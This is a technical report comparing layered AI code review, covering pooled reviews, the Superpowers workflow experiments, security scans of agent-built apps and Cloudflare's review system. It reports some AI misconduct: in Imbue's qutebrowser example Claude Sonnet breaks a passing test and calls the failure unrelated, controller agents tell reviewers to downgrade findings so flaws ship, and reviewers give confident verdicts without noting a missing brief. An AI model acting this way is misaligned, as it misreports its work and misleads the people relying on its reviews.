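When models are closer in strength, mixing families adds little. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised recall from 57% to 61%. Combining one review each from Sol, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 instead gave 60%. Bugs that are easy for one model to find also seem largely to be easy for others. In Paina and colleagues' audits, another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that nine runs of Luna had all missed, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had caught.

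### Models reviewing their own code

A model can often recognise flaws in its own code when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a formal proof tool had shown to be vulnerable and gave each back to the model that wrote it. The models identified 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. However, the request explicitly mentioned security, which ordinary review instructions may not, and a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms on safe code, as the FreeBSD test shows.

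Starting a fresh session may not improve review much. Song found that a model reviewing its own work scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that was not significant.

Thinking time may matter more when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. OpenAI reduced its reviewer's thinking budget and measured how many known bugs it still caught. Recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test set contained only problems that people had already identified, so the results don't cover any others the reviewer found. They still suggest that a team whose agents write most of the code should be more cautious about reducing the thinking budget than studies of human-written pull requests would imply.

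## Experiments that merge, add or remove review passes

A benchmark of single reviews can't show the effect of changing the number of reviews in a workflow, because fixing what one review finds can break something else, and removing a reviewer changes what is left for the next one to find. Some makers of AI coding tools have tried such changes and published the results, though they measured cost far more carefully than missed defects.

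### How Superpowers merged its task reviewers

In June 2026, Superpowers still had two reviewers for each finished task. While Anthropic's top-tier model Fable was briefly available that month, Vincent asked it to make the process cheaper. He describes the work on his blog, Massively Parallel Procrastination.

Fable analysed thousands of past sessions and found that reviewers sometimes ran many git commands just to find the changes they had to review. A script that writes the diff to a file beforehand cut tokens and running time by about 10%. Fable then tried merging the two reviewers, which saved about another 15%.

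The next night, Fable ran 25 experiments with Opus as the controller and recorded a prediction before each one. The series cost about $165. Asking for shorter reports cut the reviewers' output by 41% without changing their verdicts. Limiting the controller's thinking increased its turns from 92 to 138 and doubled its output.

The best combination built a test project called "fractals" for $6.24 in one run and $6.60 in another, 43% to 58% less than the $11.67 to $14.84 an earlier combination cost. The figures don't show how much of the saving came from changes to reviewing, because the cheaper runs also used shorter progress messages, a different kind of plan, and Haiku for some of the coding.

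The combination also set the model tier of the final review. When controllers could choose, they had stopped naming a model, so reviewers ran on the session's model. In one run, all 26 reviewers were on the top tier, according to Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026). Version 6 requires the controller to name a model every time and reserves the most capable one for the whole-branch review. Fable's summary lists no experiment with a cheaper final review, so the choice of the top tier for that review rests on Vincent's judgment.

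The best combination passed two of three tests on planted defects, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for its true pass rate. According to Fable's summary, the failure came from chance variation in the reviewer and a strict judge, not from the shorter reports, and a set of five runs was still due before release. Vincent's post doesn't give the outcome of those runs.

Fable designed the experiments, interpreted them and wrote the summary that Vincent quotes. It caught three of its own measurement errors, including one that had put the saving from shorter reports at 74%. Vincent himself found that his first tests on OpenAI's Codex had shown no improvement because they were still running the old version of Superpowers. He says the gains held up once he fixed this.

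Overall, he reports about 50% less running time and 60% fewer tokens on his Anthropic tests. The release notes, which cover both Claude Code and Codex, put the token saving at almost 50%. They describe the results as similarly high in quality, but neither account includes defect counts for the two original reviewers or the merged one. The merger clearly made per-change review cheaper. It may also have lowered recall, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check.

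### Verdicts on a specification that was missing

Fable's finding about missing briefs matters more for layered review than the savings do. A task reviewer normally receives a brief that says what the code should do. When reviewers received only the diff package, they still gave confident verdicts on whether the code met its specification. They treated the project-wide constraints as the specification, and none of the five pointed out that the brief was missing.

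With only five trials, the true rate at which reviewers notice the gap could be as high as 45%, because five misses in a row would still happen about once in twenty attempts at that rate. Even then, more than half of such reviews would contain an unsupported verdict.

Suppose a brief calls for a PDF invoice and a reminder email, and the implementer builds only the PDF. A reviewer without the brief can't tell that the email is missing, and may approve the task after confirming that the PDF code follows the project's rules. That approval looks the same as one from a reviewer who had read the brief.

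A script can prevent this by refusing to start a review when an input is missing. Superpowers later added such a check for the diff. An implementer that committed to the wrong branch could leave the reviewer with an empty diff, which contained no defects to find, so the script now rejects empty commit ranges.

Reviewers can also rely too heavily on a specification they do have. In Vincent's tests for version 6.4.1, every implementer shipped the same crash, on an input that the specification implied but didn't name. Reviewers could dismiss such a crash as minor because the specification didn't mention it. Vincent now tells them to judge unmentioned behaviour by what a reasonable user would expect, and to list anything they declined to judge. Plans also name up to five inputs or failure modes that the tests would otherwise miss.

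Releasebot records a third way a per-change review can fail. In real runs, controllers told reviewers to skip a finding or to rate it "Minor at most", and the flaw shipped. Vincent has banned such instructions. A team that tests its reviewers with a clean, standard prompt could therefore overestimate them, because in daily use the controller, another agent, writes part of the prompt.

### Plans, where a checklist was enough

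Vincent has removed some review passes that checked plans rather than code. Early in 2026, Superpowers had a reviewer read each plan in chunks of under 1,000 lines, with fixes after each chunk. In March, Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers v5.0.4* (2026) announced a single review of the whole plan instead, partly because a reviewer reading one chunk "couldn't see cross-chunk dependencies". Per-change code review has the same weakness with defects that span several changes. NewReleases' *obra/superpowers v5.0.4* adds that the maximum number of review rounds fell from five to three.

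Version 5.0.6 then dropped the separate plan reviewer. The agent that writes the plan now uses a short checklist to look for contradictions, gaps and placeholders such as "TBD" in both the plan and the design document. The developers compared five versions with five trials each and found identical quality scores with and without the review loop. NewReleases' *obra/superpowers v5.0.6* reports that the loop took about 25 minutes per run, while the checklist takes about 30 seconds and finds three to five real bugs, roughly as many as the loop did.

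The announcement on Massively Parallel Procrastination, which Claude wrote at Vincent's request, doesn't explain how the quality scores worked. Identical scores may mean that the two methods are equally good, or that the scale was too coarse to separate them. Five trials per version are also too few to detect a modest difference.

The same announcement says the review loops for code stay because they "serve a different purpose". There are good reasons not to extend the result to code. The most common fault the old loop caught was a placeholder, which an author can find by searching the text. Also, the implementer, the tests or the code reviewers can still catch an error left in a plan, whereas an error that the last code review misses goes into the product.

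Vincent has since brought back a separate reader for design documents. Version 7, released in October 2026, added a subagent that reads the design as its implementer would and lists the questions the implementer would still need to ask. This is close to the perspective-based reading that Basili tested on NASA's developers.

### Pooling repeated reviews

Other researchers have added passes instead of removing them. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested pooled reviews on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half of the pull requests contained issues that human reviewers had raised, with an average of 1.9 issues in each of those. The issues range from logic errors to unclear names and missing documentation, so the recall figures cover more than bug detection.

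A model reviewed each pull request several times, and another model session then merged all the reports, keeping only the points it judged valid. The table compares ten pooled reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, with single reviews. The precision of the pooled reviews was not published but can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
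| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one review | 13.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ten reviews pooled | 30.4% | 17.1% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one review | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5, one review | 35.9% | 14.7% | 20.9% |

Pooling more than doubled Flash's recall, and the merging session removed enough false alarms to keep precision level.

Five pooled Flash reviews beat one Gemini 2.5 Pro review on F1 (20.5% against 19.4%) and cost about a third less ($0.0037 against $0.0059 per pull request). This is the best direct evidence that several cheap passes can replace one expensive pass over the same change. But pooling also improved Pro, which reached 23.8% with five reviews. A single GPT-5 review also found more of the issues than ten pooled Flash reviews, though with more false alarms.

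The gain is also much smaller than independent passes would give. If each review had the same 13.9% chance of finding any given issue, independent reviews would find 78% of the issues in ten passes. The pooled reports contained 30%, about what two or three independent reviews would find. The merging session may have discarded some correct findings, so the reviews probably found rather more than 30%.

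Zeng and colleagues also found that, in another set of five reviews by one model, 27 of about 950 issues appeared in all five. If all issues were equally difficult and the reviews were independent, a model with Pro's recall would find fewer than one issue in all five. The overlap therefore suggests that some issues are consistently easy for the model while most are hard, although Zeng and colleagues consider it low and take it as a sign that detection is largely random.

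Stronger models may gain less from pooling, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues.

One more result from Zeng and colleagues bears on whole-branch review. Recall fell steeply as pull requests contained more issues:

| Issues in the pull request | Recall of one Gemini 2.5 Pro review | Issues found per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 24.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.1% | 0.5 |
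| 4 | 11.8% | 0.5 |
| 5 or more | 8.9% | about 0.7 |

The last column, which is calculated from the other two, shows that the reviewer found about half an issue per pull request, whether there was one to find or four. Pull requests with many issues may contain harder or more debatable ones, and the review tool's prompt may encourage short reports. But if reviewers tend to stop after a few findings, a single whole-branch review will miss many local defects on a branch that has a lot of them. Reviewing each change first, or running the whole-branch review more than once, would then help.

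All these reviews covered one pull request at a time, so pooling more of them wouldn't reveal a defect that arises between two.

### Reporting only what two models agree on

AntFleet's reviewer sends each change to two strong models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and posts only the findings they have in common, rather than pooling all of them. According to its documentation, this lowers recall to that of the weaker model. Recall falls further if the two models find different defects.

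AntFleet tested its reviewer on a serious flaw in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that handles private payments. Orchard accepts a transaction only if a cryptographic proof satisfies a set of equations. Part of that set was too loose, so false inputs could pass a check on a multiplication. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, the flaw was present from May 2022 until an emergency fix on 1 June 2026. Taylor Hornby, working with Claude Opus 4.8, wrote an exploit that created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins on a private test network.

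After the flaw was disclosed, AntFleet ran its two-model reviewer on the 2021 commit that introduced it. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social media posts, relays AntFleet's account. The reviewer missed the flaw but reported other problems close to it. AntFleet then added about 50 lines of background on the subject to the prompt, and GPT-5 identified the type of flaw in roughly 140 seconds for less than a dollar. AntFleet concluded that requiring both models to agree suits everyday pull requests, where it limits noise, but not deep security audits.

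The conclusion is reasonable, but this case is weak support for it. Clauday doesn't say whether either model found the flaw in the first run. If neither did, the agreement rule made no difference and the models lacked the background. AntFleet also wrote its 50 lines after the flaw had become public, so it would be hard to keep hindsight out of them. A proper test would run both models on many known flaws and count the correct findings the rule discards and the false alarms it prevents.

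### Repairs that break working code

Every extra finding, right or wrong, may lead an agent to edit the code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports experiments on the effects of those edits. Imbue selected 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that checks each solution with hidden tests, and used subsets in separate trials. One agent wrote the code, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, acted on the review.

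The review and repair steps did not change the mean test score significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. The reviews still led to some useful fixes. In one trial, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup on every call because it never recorded that the setup was finished. The fixer corrected this, but no test checked for it. In another task, all four combinations of fixer and review format raised the score from 22 to 23 out of 23.

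To check whether the process does harm, Imbue ran it on 15 tasks where the code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight of the tasks, and six of those issues were requests for more tests. After the fixer acted on the reviews, one of the 15 solutions (7%) no longer passed, though with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as about 30%.

In an example from the browser project qutebrowser, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how the program reads colours. The reviewer sensibly asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but it also rewrote the rounding, which broke a test that had passed before. Sonnet saw the failure but described it as unrelated and left it unfixed.

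Imbue then ran 64 trials on 16 tasks to measure how much code the fixers changed. The fixer received either the reviewer's full reasoning, which was more than 6,000 characters long, or a summary of under 1,000 characters.

| Fixer | Review text | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

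In the worst case, Sonnet received a full review of a solution that passed 16 of 17 tests. It rewrote parts of eight files, and the result passed only 8 tests. With the summary, it changed four lines and addressed the same three issues, and the result still passed 16. Giving the fixer permission to skip anything it wasn't confident about also stopped Sonnet's worst failures, and the exact wording made little difference.

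A team can therefore lose part of the benefit of a top-tier review by giving the findings to a cheap fixer. The qutebrowser case also shows why a failing test should block the repair automatically, so that the fixer doesn't decide whether the failure matters.

Imbue recommends reviewing small changes while the agent is still working, as well as reviewing the pull request, so that problems don't build up. That may be good advice, but Imbue's experiments didn't compare the two kinds of review.

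### Dropping the task reviewers and keeping the final one

None of the experiments discussed so far in this report compares cheap per-change reviews with a top-tier whole-branch review on the same branches, so any answer has to rest on evidence about parts of the question.

The closest thing to a trial is a change that Vincent made to Superpowers in September 2026, but it removes the task reviews and keeps the whole-branch review. In the mode called Native, a single session carries out the whole plan, then a new session on the most capable model reviews the whole branch. According to Releasebot, this is the cheapest way to run a plan and works well with a mid-tier model writing the code.

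According to the instructions for this mode in Tessl's *executing-plans*, using separate implementers and reviewers for each task means paying for several sessions to read the same code from the beginning. Tests check each task instead, and only the final reviewer reads the code without having written it. The agent must get at least one whole-branch review from that reviewer and must not substitute its own reading of the diff, because the same author has the "same blind spots".

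If Vincent is right, a team that can afford only one layer should keep the expensive one. However, he gives reasons in his instructions but no measurements, and the release notes don't list how many defects each mode misses. He still recommends task reviewers for people who want every task checked, and for plans so long that the session would lose track of its earlier work.

Per-task tests can also miss problems elsewhere in the project, as can a reviewer who sees only the diff. When a task named one test file, agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 trial runs, so a broken test in another file went unnoticed. Vincent now tells agents to run the project's whole test suite.

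Running both modes on the same plan would be fairly easy, since they use the same files to record progress. This would show which workflow produces better software for the money, but not which review finds more, because the two modes would write different code with different defects. To compare the reviews, all the reviewers would have to read identical finished branches before any repairs.

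## Security scans of AI-built applications, change by change and whole

*Anthropic’s Claude Generates the Most Unresolved Security Flaws in AI-Built Applications* (2026) is a study by DryRun Security, which sells AI security review. Three coding agents each built two applications through a series of pull requests. DryRun's review agent scanned every pull request before the next feature was started, and its DeepScan tool scanned the finished codebases. The study gives clear examples of flaws that can look harmless in a diff. But the published results don't show how many of the flaws left at the end had already come up in the pull request scans.

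### Two applications and thirty pull requests

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the setup in more detail. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two applications were a web app for tracking children's allergies and family contacts, and a browser racing game with high scores and multiplayer. The specifications were realistic, and the prompts contained no security guidance.

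DryRun also scanned the starting code, which gives these totals for whole-codebase scans:

| Application | Issues at the start | Final, Claude | Final, Gemini | Final, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web app | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Across 38 scans, DryRun counted 143 issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) had at least one. The 38 matches one scan per pull request plus two starting scans and six final ones. If the 143 issues cover all of these scans, 62 come from the whole-codebase scans and 81 from the pull requests, or 2.7 per pull request. A flaw that DryRun found in a pull request and again at the end would then count twice, so there were probably fewer than 143 distinct flaws.

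Neither account mentions a manual check of the findings, so some may be false alarms. The counts may also leave out some flaws, since DryRun's tool found 88% of the planted vulnerabilities in the company's own 2025 test.

DryRun's main finding is that Claude left the most unresolved high-severity flaws. But each agent built each application only once, and the final totals were as close as 8, 7 and 6, so the ranking could easily change in a second run. It might also change with a different framework (the ready-made code that a web program builds on). Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web app in two repositories, three times each, and attacked the results with 33 fixed exploit tests. They found that the scores mostly reflected the framework.

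Many of the flaws DryRun describes would be visible in a single diff. In the game, all three agents gave the secret that signs login tokens a fallback value in the code, along these lines:

```
+ secret = environment.get("TOKEN_SECRET", "change-me")
```

If the server's operator forgets to set the secret, anyone who has read this line can forge a login. All three game servers also accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's browser without checking them. These defects are mostly local, and a cheap per-change reviewer has a fair chance of recognising them, but the next two flaws are harder to see.

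### The login check that missed the WebSocket

A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time, which suits a multiplayer game. An ordinary web request ends after one response. A WebSocket begins as a request to "upgrade" the connection, and servers often handle upgrades in separate code from their other routes.

All three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests as middleware, which is code that runs before a route's own code. None of them attached it to the code that accepts upgrades. In simplified form, the two features might look like this:

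```
player accounts:
+ function require_login(request):
+     if not valid_token(request): reject(request)
+ api.before_each_route(require_login)

multiplayer:
+ server.on_upgrade(request):
+     socket = accept(request)
+     join_race(socket)
```

The first diff correctly checks for a login on every API route, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the whole game now requires one. The second diff accepts a connection and puts the player in a race, which works when someone tries it. But it doesn't call `require_login` before `accept`, so anyone can connect without logging in.

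Help Net Security reports that the game's third pull request added player login but doesn't say when multiplayer was added. The order affects which review could have found the flaw. If accounts came first, the reviewer of the multiplayer change sees a new entry point with no check. A reviewer with only the diff can't tell whether the check runs somewhere else, but one with access to the repository can look up `before_each_route` and discover that upgrades bypass it.

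If multiplayer came first, it was fine when it was added, because the game had no accounts. The login feature introduces the flaw, but its diff doesn't touch the WebSocket code, so the reviewer would have to search for other ways into the program to catch it. A whole-branch reviewer gets both pieces of code whichever feature came first, but still has to notice a missing line.

The flaw was in all three versions of the game, and DryRun's final scan of each one reported it. These are only three cases, but they show that an AI reviewer given a whole small codebase can find an omission of this kind.

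### The rate limiter that nothing called

Rate limiting restricts how often a visitor can make a request, for example so that an attacker can't try thousands of passwords. Every codebase in the study contained middleware for this, but no agent connected it to the application:

```
the change:
+ function limit_attempts(request):
+     if attempts_last_minute(request.address) > 5: reject(request)

elsewhere, unchanged:
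  route("/login", check_password)

what the route needed:
  route("/login", limit_attempts, check_password)
```

This diff also looks finished. The function is correct, and a test that calls it directly would pass. A reviewer may even tick off "add rate limiting" in the brief, because the diff contains a rate limiter.

This flaw is much easier to find than the WebSocket one, and finding it requires neither a strong model nor a whole-branch review. A search of the repository for `limit_attempts` would return only the definition and perhaps a test, which proves that the application never uses it. A test that sends six login attempts to the running program would also fail immediately. But if a later task is supposed to connect the limiter, the reviewer of the first task can't call the missing connection a defect, so someone has to run the search again once all the tasks are done.

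The same search wouldn't expose the open WebSocket, because many routes use `require_login`. To find it, a reviewer needs a list of every entry point and has to check each one against the rule.

### What the pull-request scans had already found

A flaw in one of the final codebases could have got there in several ways, with different implications for narrow review:

| History of the flaw | What it would mean |
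|---|---|
| A pull-request scan reported it and nobody fixed it | The narrow pass worked, but the repair step failed or didn't exist |
| The evidence was within the scan's scope, but the scan missed it | The reviewer was too weak or too careless |
| The flaw arose only when a later change met earlier code | The first review could not have found it, though the later one might have |

Neither DryRun's announcement nor Help Net Security's account sorts the final findings this way, so the study shows where such flaws lie but not that narrow reviews missed them.

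The few details available are fairly favorable to the pull-request scans. Two flaws remained in Claude's game at the end of the project: an unprotected destructive operation from the first pull request, and a failure to check whether a requested record belonged to the user, from the second. Help Net Security calls these the "longest-lived unresolved findings" in the study, which suggests that the pull-request scans had reported both.

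The third pull request, which added player login and saved games, produced the largest cluster of findings for all three agents. Most of the high-severity flaws in the final games came from design choices made in that task. Reviewing that change well and fixing the problems found might have removed much of what the final scans found.

It is also unclear whether the agents received the findings. DryRun says Codex showed "stronger remediation behavior" and Gemini removed some of its flaws in later changes, but neither account mentions anyone giving the agents the scan results. If nobody did, the final totals show what happens when a team scans its changes and ignores the results.

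Help Net Security reports that DryRun recommends pairing pull-request scans with full scans because "each method catches a different class of issue". The published totals can't confirm this, though it may well be right, and DryRun profits from the conclusion. In February, five weeks before the study came out, DryRun Security (2026) launched DeepScan as a fast alternative to expensive full-repository reviews. The company presumably has the data to match the two sets of findings and could settle the question by publishing it.

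Even a full match would not isolate the effect of scope, because DryRun's pull-request reviewer probably reads more than the diff. DryRun advertises that its analysis looks at how an application behaves in context.

### Access rules in small and large applications

The game was small and new. Theori, another security company, looked at what happens in a larger program. Leano (2026) announced the results in July in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?*. The full figures are in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, from Xint, Theori's scanning product.

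Theori scanned 28 applications. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had built 27 of them from scratch, given either a careful specification for a URL shortener or a casual request for a simple message board. The other was Gnuboard, a mature PHP system for running websites, which an AI had rewritten on a modern framework with instructions to make it more secure.

The scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Merging duplicates left 513, and further checks left 434. Resource exhaustion, where an attacker or simply heavy use can overload the server, was the largest class, at 93 findings (21%). The two kinds of application had very different problems:

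| Class of flaw | 27 small applications (196 findings) | Rewritten Gnuboard (238 findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| Credentials and secrets | 18 (9%) | 0 |

The chart in Xint's report doesn't label every bar, but its totals add up only with the split shown here. In that split, injection flaws were 17% of the findings in Gnuboard, so one of the report's main claims, that they "barely showed up", is true of the small applications but not of Gnuboard.

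The access-control figures of 11% and 28% are shares of all findings, not of all access checks. The share in the small applications is low partly because resource exhaustion makes up so much of their total. But the raw counts also differ greatly, with 22 access-control flaws in 27 small applications and 66 in one large one.

Xint suggests that an ownership check is easy to write in one place, but in a big application "the rule spans hundreds of endpoints" (routes and other entry points), and a few get missed. Suppose an agent gets the rule wrong at 1% of endpoints, independently each time. An application with 10 endpoints then has about a 10% chance of containing at least one gap. At the same error rate, an application with 300 endpoints has a 95% chance of at least one gap, and an average of three.

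The rule itself also gets more complicated. In Xint's example, a user who manages board X but not board Y can edit board Y anyway. One way to produce that flaw is this line:

```
+ route("/boards/<id>/settings", require_manager, save_settings)
```

A call to `require_manager` is wrong if the function only checks that the user manages some board, not necessarily the one being accessed. A reviewer has to open the function to find out. This contextual defect is harder to spot than a missing check because the function's sensible name makes the line look protected.

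A whole-branch review might not catch the omissions either. Suppose a team adds board-level permissions to a program with 300 existing endpoints, and the agent updates 290 of them. The other ten appear in neither the branch's diff nor any task's diff, so only a reviewer who searches the repository will find them. DryRun and Theori both scanned whole codebases. For a program built from scratch on one branch, a whole-codebase scan is nearly the same as a whole-branch review, but for an existing program it covers far more.

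Theori's study has other limits. Gnuboard is a single application, and it differs from the small ones in age, language and purpose as well as size. Some of its flaws may have been in the human-written original, since Theori reports no scan of the code before the rewrite. A rewrite can copy old mistakes into new code, although SecurityWeek explains that the migration was meant to rule out such "legacy quirks".

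Theori is also inconsistent about how it confirmed the findings. It calls every finding "proven exploitable" on the download page for the Xint report and describes proof-of-concept attacks in the methods section. But in the caveats, it says the findings "are not exploit-proven" and that it checked them against the source code without running live attacks. It also says there that about 4% of findings were removed in both groups, whereas the report's counts give 25% for the small applications and 6% for Gnuboard. It seems safest to treat the 434 findings as plausible flaws that someone has checked in the code.

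Theori, like DryRun, sells the scanner that produced its results. Neither company scanned comparable software written by people, so Xint's data can't support its summary's heading, "AI Code Is More Insecure". A human baseline would show whether agents forget checks more often, and so how much review their code needs. It matters less for choosing between review layers, because a forgotten check at one endpoint in 300 is equally hard to find whether a person or an agent forgot it.

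### Flaws with evidence in several places

In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says that models now handle well-documented kinds of vulnerability better, and that these also need less context to find and fix. He thinks models still struggle with flaws that require understanding the whole system, such as how many requests per second it should handle.

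A whole-branch reviewer would also fail on that last example if the team never wrote the number down. Seeing more code helps only when the code contains the answer. Otherwise the reviewer needs a requirements document or someone to ask.

But most of the critical flaws in Theori's small applications don't fit Wesie's account. Of the 23 that Xint rated critical, 11 involved exposed secrets or weak password storage, and another six came from debug settings or unsafe dependencies. A reviewer could often recognise these from a line or two. So some of the worst flaws in a new application may be the easiest for a cheap, narrow pass to catch, while many access-control flaws require reading more of the code.

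Flaws also appear when there is only one task to review. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test by Ilya Kabanov of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 200 coding tasks. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test. Checkmarx, a security vendor, paid for the study and says it didn't influence the design or conclusions. Because the tasks targeted known weaknesses, flaws were probably more common than in ordinary work. Even so, stronger coding models haven't removed the need to look for flaws within single changes.

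Familiar flaws can become hard to judge when the evidence is spread out. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a search for vulnerabilities in 11 large open-source Python web applications. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, had trouble tracing data across functions and files:

| Type of flaw reported | Reports | Correct | Precision |
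|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's input runs as code in another visitor's browser) | 74 | 12 | 16% |
| Access to another user's records | 59 | 13 | 22% |

Reports of SQL injection had the lowest precision, although it is a well-known flaw and models usually spot it in a diff of a few lines. In a real application, the input may arrive in one file, pass through a cleaning function in a second and reach the database in a third. A reviewer that doesn't follow the whole path may report a vulnerability that the cleaning function already prevents.

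These figures come from an old model and measure precision, so they don't show how many multi-file flaws Claude Code missed. The best evidence on how recall changes when a flaw spans several files still comes from studies of general defects rather than security flaws. Both Sonnet 4.5 in *AACR-Bench* and Dunsmore's students found a smaller share of the defects that required information from elsewhere in the code.

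None of these security studies traces a flaw back through several changes that reviewers had approved one at a time. DryRun could do so with the pull requests it already has, using fixed exploit tests like those of Ong and Vikati. For the WebSocket flaw, the test would try to connect without logging in, and DryRun would run it on the game as it stood after each pull request. Before the game has accounts, the connection should succeed. The flaw begins with the first pull request after which an anonymous connection succeeds when it shouldn't. That pull request's diff would show what evidence was available to a reviewer who saw only that change, and DryRun's scan of it would show whether the reviewer used that evidence.

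## Reports from companies and projects that run AI review

Companies that review every change with AI have far larger samples than any of the experiments. Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, published figures for 131,246 reviews from one month. But companies mostly count what their reviewers reported and how developers responded. These counts help judge cost and false alarms but show little about missed defects.

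### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that reviews merge requests (pull requests) across the company's repositories. Cloudflare first tried several existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible. It then gave a model the diff and asked for bugs, but the model returned vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist. Cloudflare now divides the work among up to seven specialist reviewers, and a coordinator decides which of their findings to post.

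Before any model sees the code, a program removes files such as dependency lists and most generated code. It also sorts each merge request into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Which changes | Who reviews them | Reviews in the month | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | One general reviewer and the coordinator | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | Three reviewers and the coordinator | 27,558 | $0.67 |
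| Full | Anything larger, or any file whose path looks security-related | All the specialists and the coordinator | 78,611 | $1.68 |

Each specialist looks for one class of problem but can open any file in the repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex do the code quality, security and performance reviews. Kimi K2.5 does lighter reviews of documentation, release files and the project's instructions for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which Cloudflare classes as top-tier, work only as coordinators. On trivial changes, Sonnet replaces Opus as coordinator.

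Cloudflare found that the most valuable part of a specialist's prompt was the list of things to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must skip problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. This rule reduces noise but could also hide an omission like the unprotected PDF route, since a forgotten route is unchanged code.

The coordinator merges duplicate findings and discards speculation, nitpicks and false alarms, reading the source code to check uncertain findings. It then applies fixed rules. A single warning doesn't prevent approval, but the coordinator withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if any finding is critical. When the developer pushes a fix, the coordinator checks it against its earlier comments.

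This use of a strong model differs from the final review in Superpowers, where the strongest model reads the branch and looks for defects itself. Suppose Cloudflare's specialists find 60 of 100 defects and also file 140 false alarms. A coordinator that keeps 95% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones would post 57 real defects and 14 false alarms. Precision would rise from 30% to 80%, but recall would drop from 60% to 57%. Even a coordinator that judged every finding correctly would miss any defect the specialists missed, unless it happened to notice the defect while checking the code.

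### What Cloudflare's numbers show

The month's reviews covered 48,095 merge requests, averaging 2.7 reviews each because developers kept pushing fixes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per merge request. Top-tier models accounted for about 52% of the cost, so replacing them with mid-tier models, which also cost money, would save less than that. Kimi is counted as free here because it runs on Cloudflare's own platform, so another team would pay more.

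Cloudflare counts 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The number of distinct problems may be lower, because each new review of a merge request has to list any earlier finding that the developer hasn't fixed. Cloudflare also states that the security specialist had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its table gives the code quality specialist 8.6% (6,460 of 74,898). The code quality specialist produced 87% of the critical findings in the table, although Cloudflare doesn't report how many of them were correct.

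Cloudflare is proudest of its low override rate. Engineers forced an approval by commenting "break glass" on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. But the rules favour approval, so most merge requests give engineers nothing to override. A more useful rate would divide the overrides by the number of blocked merge requests, which Cloudflare doesn't give. Overrides also don't reveal missed defects, because a developer has no reason to override a review that approved the change.

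Cloudflare says that its AI reviewers struggle with the reasons behind a design, with bugs that depend on precise timing, and with effects on other systems. They can flag a change to an interface but can't verify that every program using the interface has changed to match. A whole-branch review by a top-tier model would have the same trouble if those programs were in other repositories.

### Parallel passes, agents and added history

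Anthropic charges far more for a review than Cloudflare spends on one. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a service that sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel, verifies what they find and ranks it by severity. Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes on average. Larger changes get more agents. The announcement doesn't identify the models or give the number of agents, so a buyer can't tell whether the higher price pays for stronger models, more passes or longer reading.

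Anthropic runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Pull requests under 50 lines averaged 0.5 findings, or at least 10 per 1,000 lines, while those over 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, or fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines. The rate may be lower because large changes contain more routine code or because the reviewers miss more in them. The system still reported more findings on large pull requests, whereas the single Gemini reviews in *SWR-Bench* seemed to stop after an average of half a finding.

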